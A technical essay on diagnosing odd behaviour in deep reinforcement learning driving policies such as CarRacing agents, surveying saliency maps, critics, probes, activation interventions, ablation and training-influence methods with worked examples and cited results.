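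A gradient only describes tiny changes. If a network already responds as strongly as it can to a grey strip, making the strip slightly darker has no effect, although removing it might. Integrated gradients deal with this by starting from a neutral picture b, called the baseline, and changing it gradually into x:

S_n = (x_n − b_n) × average of ∂F/∂x_n along the way.

The map depends heavily on the choice of baseline. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* used a blurred copy of the picture as the baseline, with 20 steps. Blurring leaves flat areas unchanged, so x_n − b_n is zero there and the map is blank, whatever the policy does with those areas. CarRacing's pictures are mostly flat grey and green. With this baseline, a policy that steered by the size of a patch of grass would appear to use only the patch's edges.

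Another kind of map comes from covering or blurring one small area at a time. Early versions used a grey square. According to Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Greydanus and colleagues (2018) pointed out that a policy might take the square for a grey object, so they blurred the area instead. In CarRacing, a grey square could look like road. The altered picture is

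x′ = (1 − M) × x + M × blur(x),

where M is 1 at the centre of the area and falls to 0 around it. The saliency of that area is ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖, the size of the change in the output. The network has to run once for every position, so a map with a position every four pixels takes 576 runs.

Blurring part of the picture can also mislead. Dai and colleagues trained policies to move simulated robot arms to a target, and some of these policies confused the blurred spot with the target. The researchers got better maps by filling the area from an average of many pictures. In CarRacing, where the road usually runs up the middle, this filling could mislead by adding a faint piece of road to the grass.

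The third kind of map is a learned mask. A second network takes the picture and outputs a number m between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the policy then receives the picture multiplied by m. Training minimises

‖π(x) − π(m × x)‖ + α × (sum of m),

where π is the policy's action. The first term keeps the action the same and the second hides as much of the picture as possible. Without the second term, the mask could simply leave everything visible.

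*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of highlighting the parts of the picture a policy uses, by letting policies play with only the highlighted parts visible. In the racing game Enduro, the average return was 2755 with a learned mask, 1741 with a map made by altering small areas of the picture, and 820 with a gradient map. The test is biased towards the mask, because only the mask was trained to keep the policy working when part of the picture is hidden.

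### One map for each output

Steering, gas and brake can depend on different parts of the picture, so each needs its own map. For example, the speed bar might affect the gas but not the steering, and a distant bend might affect the brake before it affects the steering. The critic also needs a separate map, partly because its output is so much larger than the action values. If covering a patch changes the steering by 0.3 and the predicted return by 2 points, the combined change is √(0.3² + 2²) = 2.02, which is almost the same as the change in predicted return alone.

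A critic map can't replace a policy map either, because the critic's prediction doesn't reliably show what the policy is pursuing, as in CoinRun. Some critics don't even receive the picture. In *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024), the policy received the camera image, but the critic received the shape of the course instead.

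Their published maps are for steering, so they don't show what affects the throttle or brake. The maps combine two calculations. The first, Grad-CAM, takes the feature maps A_k from the last convolutional layer and calculates

L = max(0, sum of w_k × A_k),

where w_k is the average gradient of the steering output with respect to feature map k. This layer has only 4 by 4 positions, so the result is very coarse. Vasco and colleagues sharpen it by multiplying it by a pixel-level gradient map from which they have removed the negative values.

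Grad-CAM was designed for recognising objects, where a positive value means evidence for the object. For steering, positive and negative values mean opposite directions. Removing the negative values leaves only the features that push the steering one way, so it makes sense to produce a second map for the other direction.

CarRacing adds two complications. If the network's mean steering is 1.7 and the code clips it to 1, small changes to the mean don't alter the clipped value, so its gradient map is blank. Mapping the mean before clipping is better, but the map can then show features that don't affect the car, such as one that raises the steering from 0.6 to 0.9 when the front wheels are already at full lock.

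### An example with a kerb

CarRacing draws a red and white kerb on the inside of sharp bends. Suppose a policy turns into these bends too early, and its steering map is bright around the kerb. To check the map, the investigator saves pictures of sharp left-hand bends from many tracks, covers the kerb with flat green and records the network's mean steering. For comparison, they cover a strip of grass of the same size and shape beside the opposite edge of the road. The numbers in this table are made up.

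| Picture | Steering, unchanged | Kerb covered | Change | Grass covered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.17 | +0.21 | −0.37 | +0.01 |
| 2 | −0.34 | −0.15 | +0.19 | −0.36 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.36 | −0.12 | +0.24 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| 4 | −0.30 | −0.26 | +0.04 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Average | −0.345 | −0.175 | +0.17 | −0.34 | +0.005 |

Without the kerb, the policy steers left about half as strongly, while covering the grass makes almost no difference. The policy therefore seems to respond to the kerb, at least in three of the four pictures. The fourth should be examined more closely, since the kerb might be further away there.

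For the comparison to work, the green shade has to differ slightly from the grass, because painting grass in its own colour changes nothing and the measured effect would always be zero. The cover should also follow the kerb's outline. The kerb is only about two pixels wide, as calculated from the source code, so a round patch with a radius of five pixels, like the one Dai and colleagues used, would also hide the edge of the road. If the policy receives stacked frames, the kerb has to be covered in all of them.

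### Policies that show what they select

It is also possible to design a policy so that only a few parts of the picture reach the part that steers. The patch-selecting agent in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* cuts the picture into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels. Each patch consists of 147 colour values, which form one row of a table X. Two small learned matrices, W_k and W_q, reduce each row to four numbers, and the agent calculates

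A = softmax(XW_k (XW_q)ᵀ / √147).

The softmax makes each row of A add up to 1, so the paper describes each row as one patch dividing a single vote among all the patches. Each column's total is the number of votes that patch receives, which is 1 on average. The agent takes the ten patches with the most votes and passes their positions, 20 numbers in all, to a small recurrent controller. Picking the top ten has no useful gradient, so the researchers used an evolutionary search to train the agent, which has only 3,667 weights.

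The selected patches lay mostly along the road's border and moved to the next bend before the car turned. Patches with red and white kerb markings received the most votes, and patches with almost no votes were mostly featureless. Identical patches get the same number of votes wherever they are in the image, which may be partly why the agent crossed to a fake lane.

The 2025 successor by Pinto and Tavares reduces the controller's input further, to a single object. A picture contains about 13 colour regions. The agent describes each with 11 numbers, covering properties such as colour, size and position, and selects one region by a similar vote. The controller receives only the centre of that region.

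The single-object agent averaged 910 points on 400 new CarRacing tracks, compared with 889 for a patch-selecting agent retrained on the same reduced budget. It usually selected the smaller area of grass, which tends to lie on the side the car has to turn towards, so it could drive well without ever passing the road's position to its controller.

The agent's behaviour in another task, Doom Take Cover, is a reason to interpret such selections cautiously. The player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters, but the single-object agent ignored the fireballs. It selected the rightmost monster and moved left and right in a steady rhythm, which works because the monsters aim at the player's current position. It scored 931 ± 57, which was not statistically significantly different from the 959 ± 59 scored by the patch-selecting agent, which did select fireballs.

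Pinto and Tavares suggest that the patch-selecting agent may also have relied on rhythmic movement and made no use of the fireballs' positions. Its highlighted patches show what information the controller receives but not how the controller uses it, so they can't confirm that the agent was dodging fireballs, though a viewer would naturally conclude this. Fireballs may still be useful to some controllers, since a version that passed ten objects to the controller scored 1193 and seemed to react to fireballs more. That version also had other changes, so the number of objects may not fully explain these results.

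The agent is not completely blind to patches that lose the vote, because they also cast votes and can affect which patches win. The controller's memory can also retain positions from earlier frames.

An investigator can test how the controller uses its input by changing the positions it receives without changing the picture. In CarRacing, they could shift one selected position by five pixels and record the steering. In Doom, they could replace the fireballs' positions with those from another moment. If the player's movements stay the same, the controller probably wasn't using the fireballs' positions.

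Training a patch-selecting agent doesn't help much in diagnosing an ordinary PPO policy that already behaves oddly, because the new agent may not have the same problem or may have it for a different reason.

### Why a convincing map can be wrong

Greydanus and colleagues used saliency maps to describe strategies in Atari games, such as digging a tunnel through the wall of bricks in Breakout. Atrey and colleagues (2020) tested such explanations by changing the game scene, for example by mirroring the wall. If a policy responds to the tunnel, its response should move with the tunnel when the wall is mirrored. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) reports that many of the explanations did not hold up and many were too vague to disprove. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic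 Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) reports that Atrey and colleagues also found that experiments had verified only 7% of the claims.

More fundamentally, a map may not reflect anything the network has learned. Beylier and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues (2018) as evidence that maps have only a limited ability to show what a network has learned. Some maps may mainly trace the edges in a picture, and so would look much the same for any network. An investigator can check this by replacing the trained weights with random ones and making the map again. If the kerb is just as bright as before, its brightness is not evidence that the policy learned to use it. This check is particularly important in CarRacing because kerbs and road edges stand out so clearly that a simple edge detector would produce a convincing map.

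Dai and colleagues compared maps with measured performance. They placed a red cube near the red target and checked whether the cube showed up on the map and how often the arm still reached the target. They had trained some policies with randomised colours and textures, and given some the arm's joint positions as well as the camera image.

| Robot and training | Cube on the map | Success without cube | Success with cube |
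|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, randomised, camera and joints | Visible | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Fetch, randomised, camera only | Not visible | 98.3% | 91.3% |
| Jaco, standard, camera only | Strong | 99.5% | 27.4% |
| Jaco, standard, camera and joints | Faint | 99.5% | 25.8% |

With the Fetch arm, the cube did more harm to the policies whose map didn't show it. With the Jaco arm, one map showed the cube strongly and the other hardly at all, but performance collapsed in both cases. However, some of the mismatch between maps and performance could be due to differences between networks, because each map came from the best network of its group, while the success rates were averages over the whole group.

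According to both Gran Turismo papers, their maps resemble the gaze of human drivers, with distant features highlighted on straights. This resemblance makes the maps more believable but doesn't prove that they are accurate, because a policy could use quite different features from a person and still drive well.

Nobody knows the correct map for a trained network. Maier and colleagues are trying to provide a test case by rebuilding the Atari console as software that gradients can pass through. Their two versions reproduce all 64 supported games exactly, and every step of the calculation is known. So far they have demonstrated gradients from the joystick to the screen. Their work explains the console rather than a trained policy, so it doesn't yet show which kind of map to use for CarRacing.

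In the meantime, a planted cue offers a partial answer. The investigator could train a policy on a version of CarRacing in which a coloured square in the corner shows the direction of the next bend, then change the square to confirm whether the policy uses it. If the policy uses the square but the map doesn't highlight it, that kind of map is a poor choice for the real problem.

### Matching actions or matching rewards

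Yang and colleagues argue that most maps have the wrong target, because masks and similar methods are used to find the parts of the picture that keep the action the same, while a policy is trained to earn reward. Steering 0.12 or 0.15 to the left may avoid a collision equally well, so the features that determine the exact number may not matter.

Their alternative is a mask that keeps the reward the same. It maximises

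−(r − r′)² − α × (sum of m),

where r is the reward after the policy acts on the full picture and r′ is the reward after it acts on the masked one. Gradients can't pass through the simulator, so they trained the mask with PPO.

Duckietown is a driving simulator whose road has a white line on each side and a yellow line in the middle. In this simulator, the action-matching mask highlighted all three lines, while the reward-matching mask mainly highlighted the white line on the right. Removing only the yellow line left the policy's return about the same. Removing only the left line reduced it slightly, and removing only the right line reduced it sharply.

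This is good evidence that the return depends mainly on the right-hand line, but it doesn't show that the steering ignores the yellow line. The masked policy's actions matched the original ones less closely without the yellow line and more closely when the researchers added two extra yellow lines. Yang and colleagues explain that the line helps locate the car precisely enough to reproduce the same action.

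They also trained a policy on a road without a yellow line, and the action-matching mask still highlighted the line when it was present. They consider this further proof that the highlight was false. But a network can respond to something absent from its training, as the failures on blue grass suggest. Comparing this policy's steering with and without the line would be a more direct test.

Whether to match actions or rewards depends on the question. If a car zigzags without losing any reward, a reward-matching mask need not preserve whatever causes the zigzag, so an action-matching map is the better choice. If the car keeps missing tiles, matching rewards makes more sense. Yang and colleagues accept that action matching helps people predict what a policy will do, and they hope the two approaches can complement each other.

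Reward matching would also need adapting to CarRacing. A single steering command barely moves the front wheels, so it has almost no effect on that frame's reward. Yang and colleagues describe a version that compares rewards over several steps, and report results for ten steps. Ten frames in CarRacing last only 0.2 seconds, so the comparison would probably need to cover more frames.

### From a map to a test

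Researchers who still use saliency maps mostly accept these criticisms and treat the maps as a source of hypotheses. Beylier and colleagues add up the saliency within each object, average it over a fixed set of pictures, and compare the averages between policies or stages of training. They repeat the main results with other kinds of map and check them against behaviour. They report that this method revealed unintended strategies and reliance on redundant inputs in Atari games and in simulated tasks with a muscle-driven body.

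For the policy that turns in too early, the whole procedure could look like this:

1. **Map:** Make steering maps for at least 50 pictures taken just before an early turn, and for as many from normal turns. Add up the saliency on the kerb, road edge, grass and dashboard separately. The simulator knows where each of them is, so a script can do this.
2. **Predict:** Write down what should happen if the kerb is the cause. For example, the car should turn in later at the same bends when the kerbs are missing.
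3. **Change the scene:** Run the policy on the same tracks without kerbs. According to the source code, kerbs are only painted on and don't affect grip, so the physics stays the same. As a control, paint similar strips on the grass away from the road.
4. **Measure:** Compare where the car starts to turn and how many tiles it misses.

The result may differ from that of the test on saved pictures. Without kerbs, the car might still turn in at the same place, because the road's edge provides much the same information over the next few frames.

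*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) tested a saliency map for PilotNet, a network that steers a car from camera images, by altering those images. The researchers enlarged the highlighted regions by 30 pixels, then shifted either these regions or the rest of the image sideways. Shifting only the background affected the steering much less than shifting the highlighted regions, which supports the map as a whole but doesn't show which of the highlighted objects mattered.

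Vasco and colleagues did something similar by blacking out pixels. Their Gran Turismo policy consistently completed laps with up to 10% of the pixels blacked out at random, but it performed significantly worse when they blacked out highlighted pixels, at most 5% of the image. However, the highlighted pixels are probably close together, and a solid black patch may do more damage than scattered dots. Blacking out a patch of the same shape elsewhere would be a fairer comparison.

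The same policy lapped faster than the best of more than 130,000 human players on each of three tracks. Its steering maps highlighted the rear-view mirror, even though there were no other cars on the road. Vasco and colleagues suggested that the policy was using the view behind the car to work out where it was, which is possible when the track never changes.

They then trained new policies with the mirror blacked out, and these still consistently beat the best human time. They concluded that attention to the mirror was a by-product of training on a fixed track. Retraining produces a different policy, however, so this result does not show what the original policy was using the mirror for.

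An investigator could test this by keeping the original weights and replacing the mirror's contents with the view from another part of the lap. This avoids showing the policy an unfamiliar black rectangle. If the policy uses the mirror to locate the car, its steering should shift towards how it normally steers at that other place. If the steering changes in no consistent direction, the policy responds to the mirror but probably doesn't use it to locate the car. If the steering stays the same, the highlight was misleading.

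## Looking inside the network and back through its training

An investigator who has a policy's weights can record the numbers the network computes between picture and action, and change those numbers to see how the behaviour changes. Saved copies of the network from earlier in training can show when an odd behaviour appeared. The critic's prediction is the easiest internal number to start with, because PPO already calculates it during training.

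### Reading the critic

The investigator plots the prediction against the discounted return the car later received, starting about a second before the odd behaviour. Suppose a car is driving at the official pace on a 300-tile track when it spins onto the grass and stays there. The returns in this table follow from the rules, but the predictions are made up.

| Frames before the spin | Return received | Critic A | Critic B |
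|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52 | 121 | 118 |
| 30 | 26 | 122 | 84 |
| 10 | 3 | 119 | 37 |
| 0 | −10 | 115 | 12 |

Critic A's value estimate stays high as the car loses control, which suggests that the estimate was wrong. Critic B's estimate falls well before the spin, so the network had detected some sign of trouble. Either no action could have saved the car by then, or the policy hadn't learned the right one. To find out which, the investigator can restore the state from 30 frames before the spin and let a scripted driver take over.

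One crash is not enough to show that a critic is wrong, because a critic predicts the average return over everything that might happen next. If only 10% of cars that approach a bend this way spin, the correct prediction 30 frames earlier is about 116, close to Critic A's. A fair test compares the average prediction with the average return over many similar approaches.

The critic can also help diagnose wrong-way driving. For a policy that never turns back, continuing the wrong way from halfway round the lap is worth about −7 points. A critic that still predicts 120 there isn't distinguishing between the two directions. If its prediction drops to around zero, the critic is probably responding to the direction or to the lack of new tiles, and it remains to explain why the policy doesn't turn round.

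This reasoning is weaker if the policy and critic are separate networks, because the critic may respond to something that the policy's layers discard. In Petrazzini and Antonelo's design, the two share a layer of 512 units, so whatever the critic uses from that layer is also available to the policy, though the policy's output may not depend on it.

### Taking apart a CoinRun policy

In 2020, researchers used a critic to investigate a PPO policy for CoinRun, a game in which a character must reach a coin. The policy had trained for about two billion steps and had no memory. The coin gives the only reward, so the critic's prediction is roughly the chance of finishing the level.

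The researchers studied the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels. They applied integrated gradients to this layer's activations instead of the pixels, with a baseline of zero, to calculate how much each activation raised or lowered the prediction. They then grouped the channels using non-negative matrix factorisation, which summarises a large table with a few recurring patterns. They labelled each group by looking at the patches of the game that activated it most. Some groups responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left.

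These labels made it possible to follow a failure step by step. The policy failed about one level in 200. In one hand-picked case, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the character was in the air, and the character drifted too far right to avoid it. In another, the policy pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made the character step off a box onto an enemy. Unlucky sampling of actions often contributed.

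A search for steps with unusually high or low advantage estimates revealed false detections. At one point the prediction jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. At another it fell from 94% to 85% when the network misidentified the crouching character as a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the character's behaviour. The same search would be easy to run on CarRacing, where a sudden jump in the prediction beside a pale patch of grass would be worth investigating.

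To check the labels, the researchers edited the network. If v is the direction in the layer's activations that corresponds to buzzsaws, multiplying the activations by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. They built this multiplication into the next layer's weights and ran each network on 10,000 levels.

| Network | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right |
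|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The edits mostly had the effects expected from the labels. The rise in the last column may be due to enemies changing direction. But when the researchers made buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original policy failed at them in 32.20% of levels, far more often than the edited policy, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. An investigator who removes a "kerb" feature from a CarRacing policy and sees little change can't conclude that the policy ignores kerbs.

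The features were also easier to interpret when training was more varied. The researchers varied the number of training levels and trained two networks at each setting, and two people judged how many features made sense.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

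The figures are averages, and the judgements behind them were rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one person found 52.5% of features interpretable and the other found 8.75%. The researchers call the link between variety and interpretability highly unproven. If it holds, CarRacing's random tracks should make features for bends easier to interpret, while its fixed colours may leave colour features hard to interpret. A policy trained on a single track would then be a poor choice for this kind of analysis.

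### Reading a quantity with a probe

Grouping features shows what stands out in a layer, while a probe tests whether the layer contains information about a quantity chosen in advance, such as speed. The probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict that quantity from the layer's activations while the network's own weights stay fixed.

For CarRacing, an investigator could run the policy on 200 tracks, including some starts from spun positions. On every tenth frame, they would save the 512 activations of the last hidden layer, along with the true speed, the angle between the car and the road, and the distance to each road edge. The probe for speed is

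predicted speed = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂h₅₁₂ + b,

where the h values are activations and linear regression finds the weights w and the constant b. Angles need two probes, one for the sine and one for the cosine, because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction. The investigator should fit the probes on 150 tracks and test them on the other 50, since neighbouring frames of one track are nearly identical.

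A good score means little without controls:

| Control | What a good score would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same probe on the raw pixels | The quantity is easy to read without the network |
| The same probe on a network with random weights | Training wasn't needed to make the quantity readable |
| A probe that receives only the action | The main probe may be inferring speed from the gas and brake |
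| Always predicting the average | The quantity hardly varies in the saved frames |

A probe could also help to explain wrong-way driving. It would use a layer's activations just after a spin to predict whether the car faces the right way. If the probe is correct 95% of the time and the policy still often drives the wrong way, missing information is probably not the cause. If the probe does no better than guessing, the layer may lack the information, although a more complex probe might still find it.

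The best examples of probing in reinforcement learning come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a recurrent network whose layers have the same 8 by 8 layout as the board. Bush, Chung and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it.

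Each probe received only the 32 activations at its own square, yet it performed far better than probes that received the board itself. The network had therefore computed something about its own future moves. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. These routes improved when the researchers made the player stand still for a few steps.

### Changing the activations

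A network can contain a quantity without using it. A probe might be able to read speed from a CarRacing policy's last layer simply because the frame stack shows motion, even if the policy's gas and brake outputs don't depend on speed. Researchers can test this by changing the activations so that the probe reads a different value, then checking whether the behaviour changes.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, did this with the smallest change that raises the probe's reading to a chosen level α:

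h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²,

where h is the list of activations and p is the probe's list of weights. For example, if p = (3, 4) and h = (0.1, 0.1), the reading is 0.7. Raising it to 1.2 means adding (0.06, 0.08). The researchers scaled the change in this way because adding a fixed multiple of p made their agent act at random.

Researchers measured how well each quantity could be read from the network and how often changing it produced the intended behaviour. The F1 score combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of actual cases it detects.

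| Quantity | F1 score of the probe | Intended behaviour followed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which each box will move | 86.4% | 43.7% |
| Which box will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% |
| Direction in which the player will move | 72.3% | 7.1% |
| Which target the player will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% |

The player's direction was fairly easy to read, but changing it rarely had the intended effect. The figure for boxes is a low estimate because the agent resisted changes that would have made the level unsolvable. It rose to 77.8% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked.

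Bush and colleagues got a stronger result for the player's direction. They built levels with a short and a long route and changed the activations to favour the long one. When they changed activations in the last layer, the player solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. For box routes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

The two results are compatible. Taufeeque and colleagues intervened at every step of ordinary levels, where the plan for the boxes usually determines where the player must go. In a level with two equally good paths, they too could control the player's path by changing its direction. A quantity can therefore matter in one situation and hardly at all in another, so a CarRacing investigator should intervene in the situations where the odd behaviour occurs.

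If a policy applies gas in sharp bends, for instance, the investigator can raise the speed reading just before the bend without changing the picture. A policy that uses this reading should brake earlier or apply less gas, which would lower m_gas. A random change of the same size serves as the control. If only the speed change reduces the gas, the policy uses speed but may underestimate it.

Taufeeque and colleagues also used experiments to explain why the player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although each step loses 0.1 points. They suspected that circling gave the recurrent network more time to compute a plan. To test this, they made the player stand still for six steps at the start, and about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced individual circles with the same number of steps standing still, the player then followed the same path for at least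 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. These experiments were more informative than reading the activations, since a probe for "currently circling" scored only 31.0%.

### Looking for features without choosing them first

Probes can only find quantities that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each has a clear meaning. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one on their agent's last recurrent layer, allowing eight active features. They found features for the player's next move, but then noticed that single channels of the original network represented the same moves more accurately. For "up", the best channel had an F1 score of 91.7% and the best autoencoder feature had 84.1%. For "left", the scores were 85.1% and 76.2%. This result comes from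 one autoencoder on one small network, but it is a good reason to look at the raw channels first.

Another approach is to replace the policy with a simpler model. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) compressed images from Atari games into 16 numbers and estimated how much each number contributed to a trained policy's choice of action. They used these estimates to find states on the border between two actions, recorded the original policy's action in each of those states, and fitted decision trees and regressions to the results.

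The trees are easy to follow, but one of their rules tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, and someone still has to find out what feature 12 responds to. For CarRacing, a tree built on speed, heading and distance to the road edge would be easier to understand, provided it copies the policy accurately during both the odd behaviour and ordinary driving.

### Methods from neuroscience

Ablation means switching off some of a neural network's units to see what happens, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to part of a brain. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, tried it on three small control tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, swinging the pole up before balancing it, and swinging up a pendulum without a cart. The policy network had 400 units in its first hidden layer and 300 in its second. The researchers set blocks of neighbouring units to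 zero, from 5% to 90% of a layer at a time.

Switching off up to half of the first layer generally made no difference to balancing, but it hurt performance on both swing-up tasks. In the second layer, even small ablations badly hurt performance on the two tasks with a cart, while losing about a third of the units did little harm on the pendulum task. Some ablations raised the return. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents swinging up and the second controlling the cart.

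That interpretation goes further than the evidence. The agents being compared were trained on different tasks, which also differ in difficulty. Neighbouring units in a fully connected layer have no special relationship, so each block is an arbitrary group. In CarRacing, it would be better to choose units by how their activity changes during the odd behaviour, and to set them to their average value, since zero may be unusual for them. The investigator also has to check ordinary driving. If switching off 20 units stops the zigzag but makes the car miss every bend, those units don't explain the zigzag in particular.

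Neuroscientists also stimulate parts of the brain to see which movements follow. Li, Peng and colleagues adapted this idea in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022). Their method records every unit, along with physical quantities such as speed and rate of turn, and splits each recording into short overlapping windows. For each window it calculates the strength of every frequency. It then matches each quantity s with the unit z that has the smallest

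discrepancy = sum over windows and frequencies of (strength in z − strength in s)².

An investigator can test whether a match is more than a coincidence by setting the unit to a high or low value and watching the car. The researchers did this with a PPO policy trained on 50 roads with light traffic in the driving simulator MetaDrive. On 20 new roads with obstacles and heavier traffic, the policy alone reached its destination 75% of the time and averaged 3.37 collisions per episode. When people could steer it by activating the matched units, it succeeded 95% of the time and averaged 0.05 collisions. The people decided what the car should do, but they acted through those units, so the units did affect the driving.

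The MetaDrive policy received measurements such as speed and lidar distances, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test networks that work from images. Their 64-step window would also be short for CarRacing, lasting 1.28 seconds at 50 frames a second. A window of that length can only separate frequencies at least about 0.8 Hz apart, so analysing a slow weave would require a longer one.

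In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) combined internal recordings with close analysis of behaviour. They trained recurrent PPO agents in ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid where an agent sees only its surroundings and has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. By splitting long paths into segments, they found that agents first explored in loops that returned to the starting point, then moved more directly between known food patches.

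They also fitted a regression to predict which patch the agents would revisit from each patch's history. An investigator could study wrong-way driving in the same way, by recording several hundred spins and predicting the direction the car takes afterwards from its heading, speed, position on the lap and the side on which it left the road. A large coefficient for one of these would suggest what to test next.

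To look for planning, Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an agent's past and future positions from its 512 hidden units. They fitted the probes on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the rest. In an article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) report that future positions were accurately predictable at least 50 to 100 steps ahead, and call this a strong indicator of planning.

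Prediction alone is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban interventions. A car's position one second ahead is also fairly predictable from its speed and the shape of the road, whether or not the policy plans. In some of the experiments, training rewarded the network for predicting the car's position, which encourages the hidden state to contain it. A CarRacing study would need to compare the probe with one that receives only the car's current speed and heading and the shape of the road, then change the hidden state to see whether the route changes.

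### Finding when the behaviour appeared

All of these methods examine a network at one point in training. If the developer saved copies of the network (checkpoints) during training, the investigator can calculate the behaviour measure for each copy on the same pictures. Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million. They found that the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

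Saving a checkpoint every 50,000 steps while training a CarRacing policy for 2.5 million steps gives 50 points on the graph. If m_gas jumps between steps 900,000 and 950,000, the investigator can restart training from the earlier checkpoint several times with different training seeds. If the policy starts using gas on sharp bends in every run, the reward or the policy's state at that checkpoint probably favours it. If this happens in only some runs, the particular driving experience collected in those steps of the original run may have been responsible.

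### Tracing it to particular experience

To identify that experience, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, score each record in a round of PPO training. A record consists of one observation, the action taken, the reward, the action's probability, the critic's prediction and the estimated advantage. The score is

influence of record i = ∇f(θ) · ∇L(θ, record i),

added up over the updates in that round that use the record. Here θ stands for the network's weights, f is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of braking in a given situation, and L is the PPO objective for that record. Each gradient is a list with one number per weight. The first gives the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase f, and the second gives the direction in which the record pushes them.

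Suppose a network has only two weights and the first gradient is (2, −1). A record with gradient (0.5, 0.2) scores 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, so it makes braking more likely. A record with gradient (−0.3, 0.4) scores −1.0, so it makes braking less likely.

Hu and colleagues used the score to follow a simulated highway car as it learned to slow down behind another vehicle. At first, the most influential records were those where slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, they came mostly from situations where the car was close behind another. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and showed no clear pattern.

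They also looked for records that reduced the expected return. In a small grid world, repeated simulations from the same state indicated that many of these records had advantage estimates with the wrong sign. Mishandled time limits in CarRacing produce the same kind of error. If the records that most strengthen an odd behaviour come from just before frame 1000, the investigator should check the critic's targets again.

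Rachum and colleagues propose using a behaviour measure as f, which would score each record by how much it strengthens a whole pattern of action, such as applying gas on sharp bends. They did not test this proposal. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas PPO code usually uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update.

A more serious limit is that the score covers only one round. A record changes the policy, the new policy collects different experience, and later updates depend on both. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the final policy would differ if one record had been left out, by tracing the effect of its removal through the later updates. In a simulated moon-landing task, some records that seemed harmful within their own round helped in the long run. The one-round score also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

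They compared both methods' predictions with the results of removing groups of records and retraining. For two simulated robots, the correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.19 and 0.22 with the new method, and 0.06 and 0.14 with the one-round method. This is a clear improvement, but a correlation of 0.2 is still weak. The test also covered only two consecutive rounds, and a habit that forms over hundreds would be harder to trace.

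Influence scores are therefore best used to choose which records to remove in a retraining experiment. The investigator can restart from the checkpoint before the jump in m_gas, repeat the next round without the 5% of records that most increased m_gas, and compare the result with removing a random 5%. Several training seeds are necessary, and training should continue for a while afterwards to see whether the behaviour returns.

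None of these experiments used CarRacing. The closest CarRacing work is by Ricciardi and colleagues, who joined half of one policy to half of another. Their tests show that the features passed between the halves can be converted from one grass colour to another, but not what those features represent. CarRacing should be convenient for finding out, since its networks are small and the simulator can supply the car's exact speed and position for every probe.
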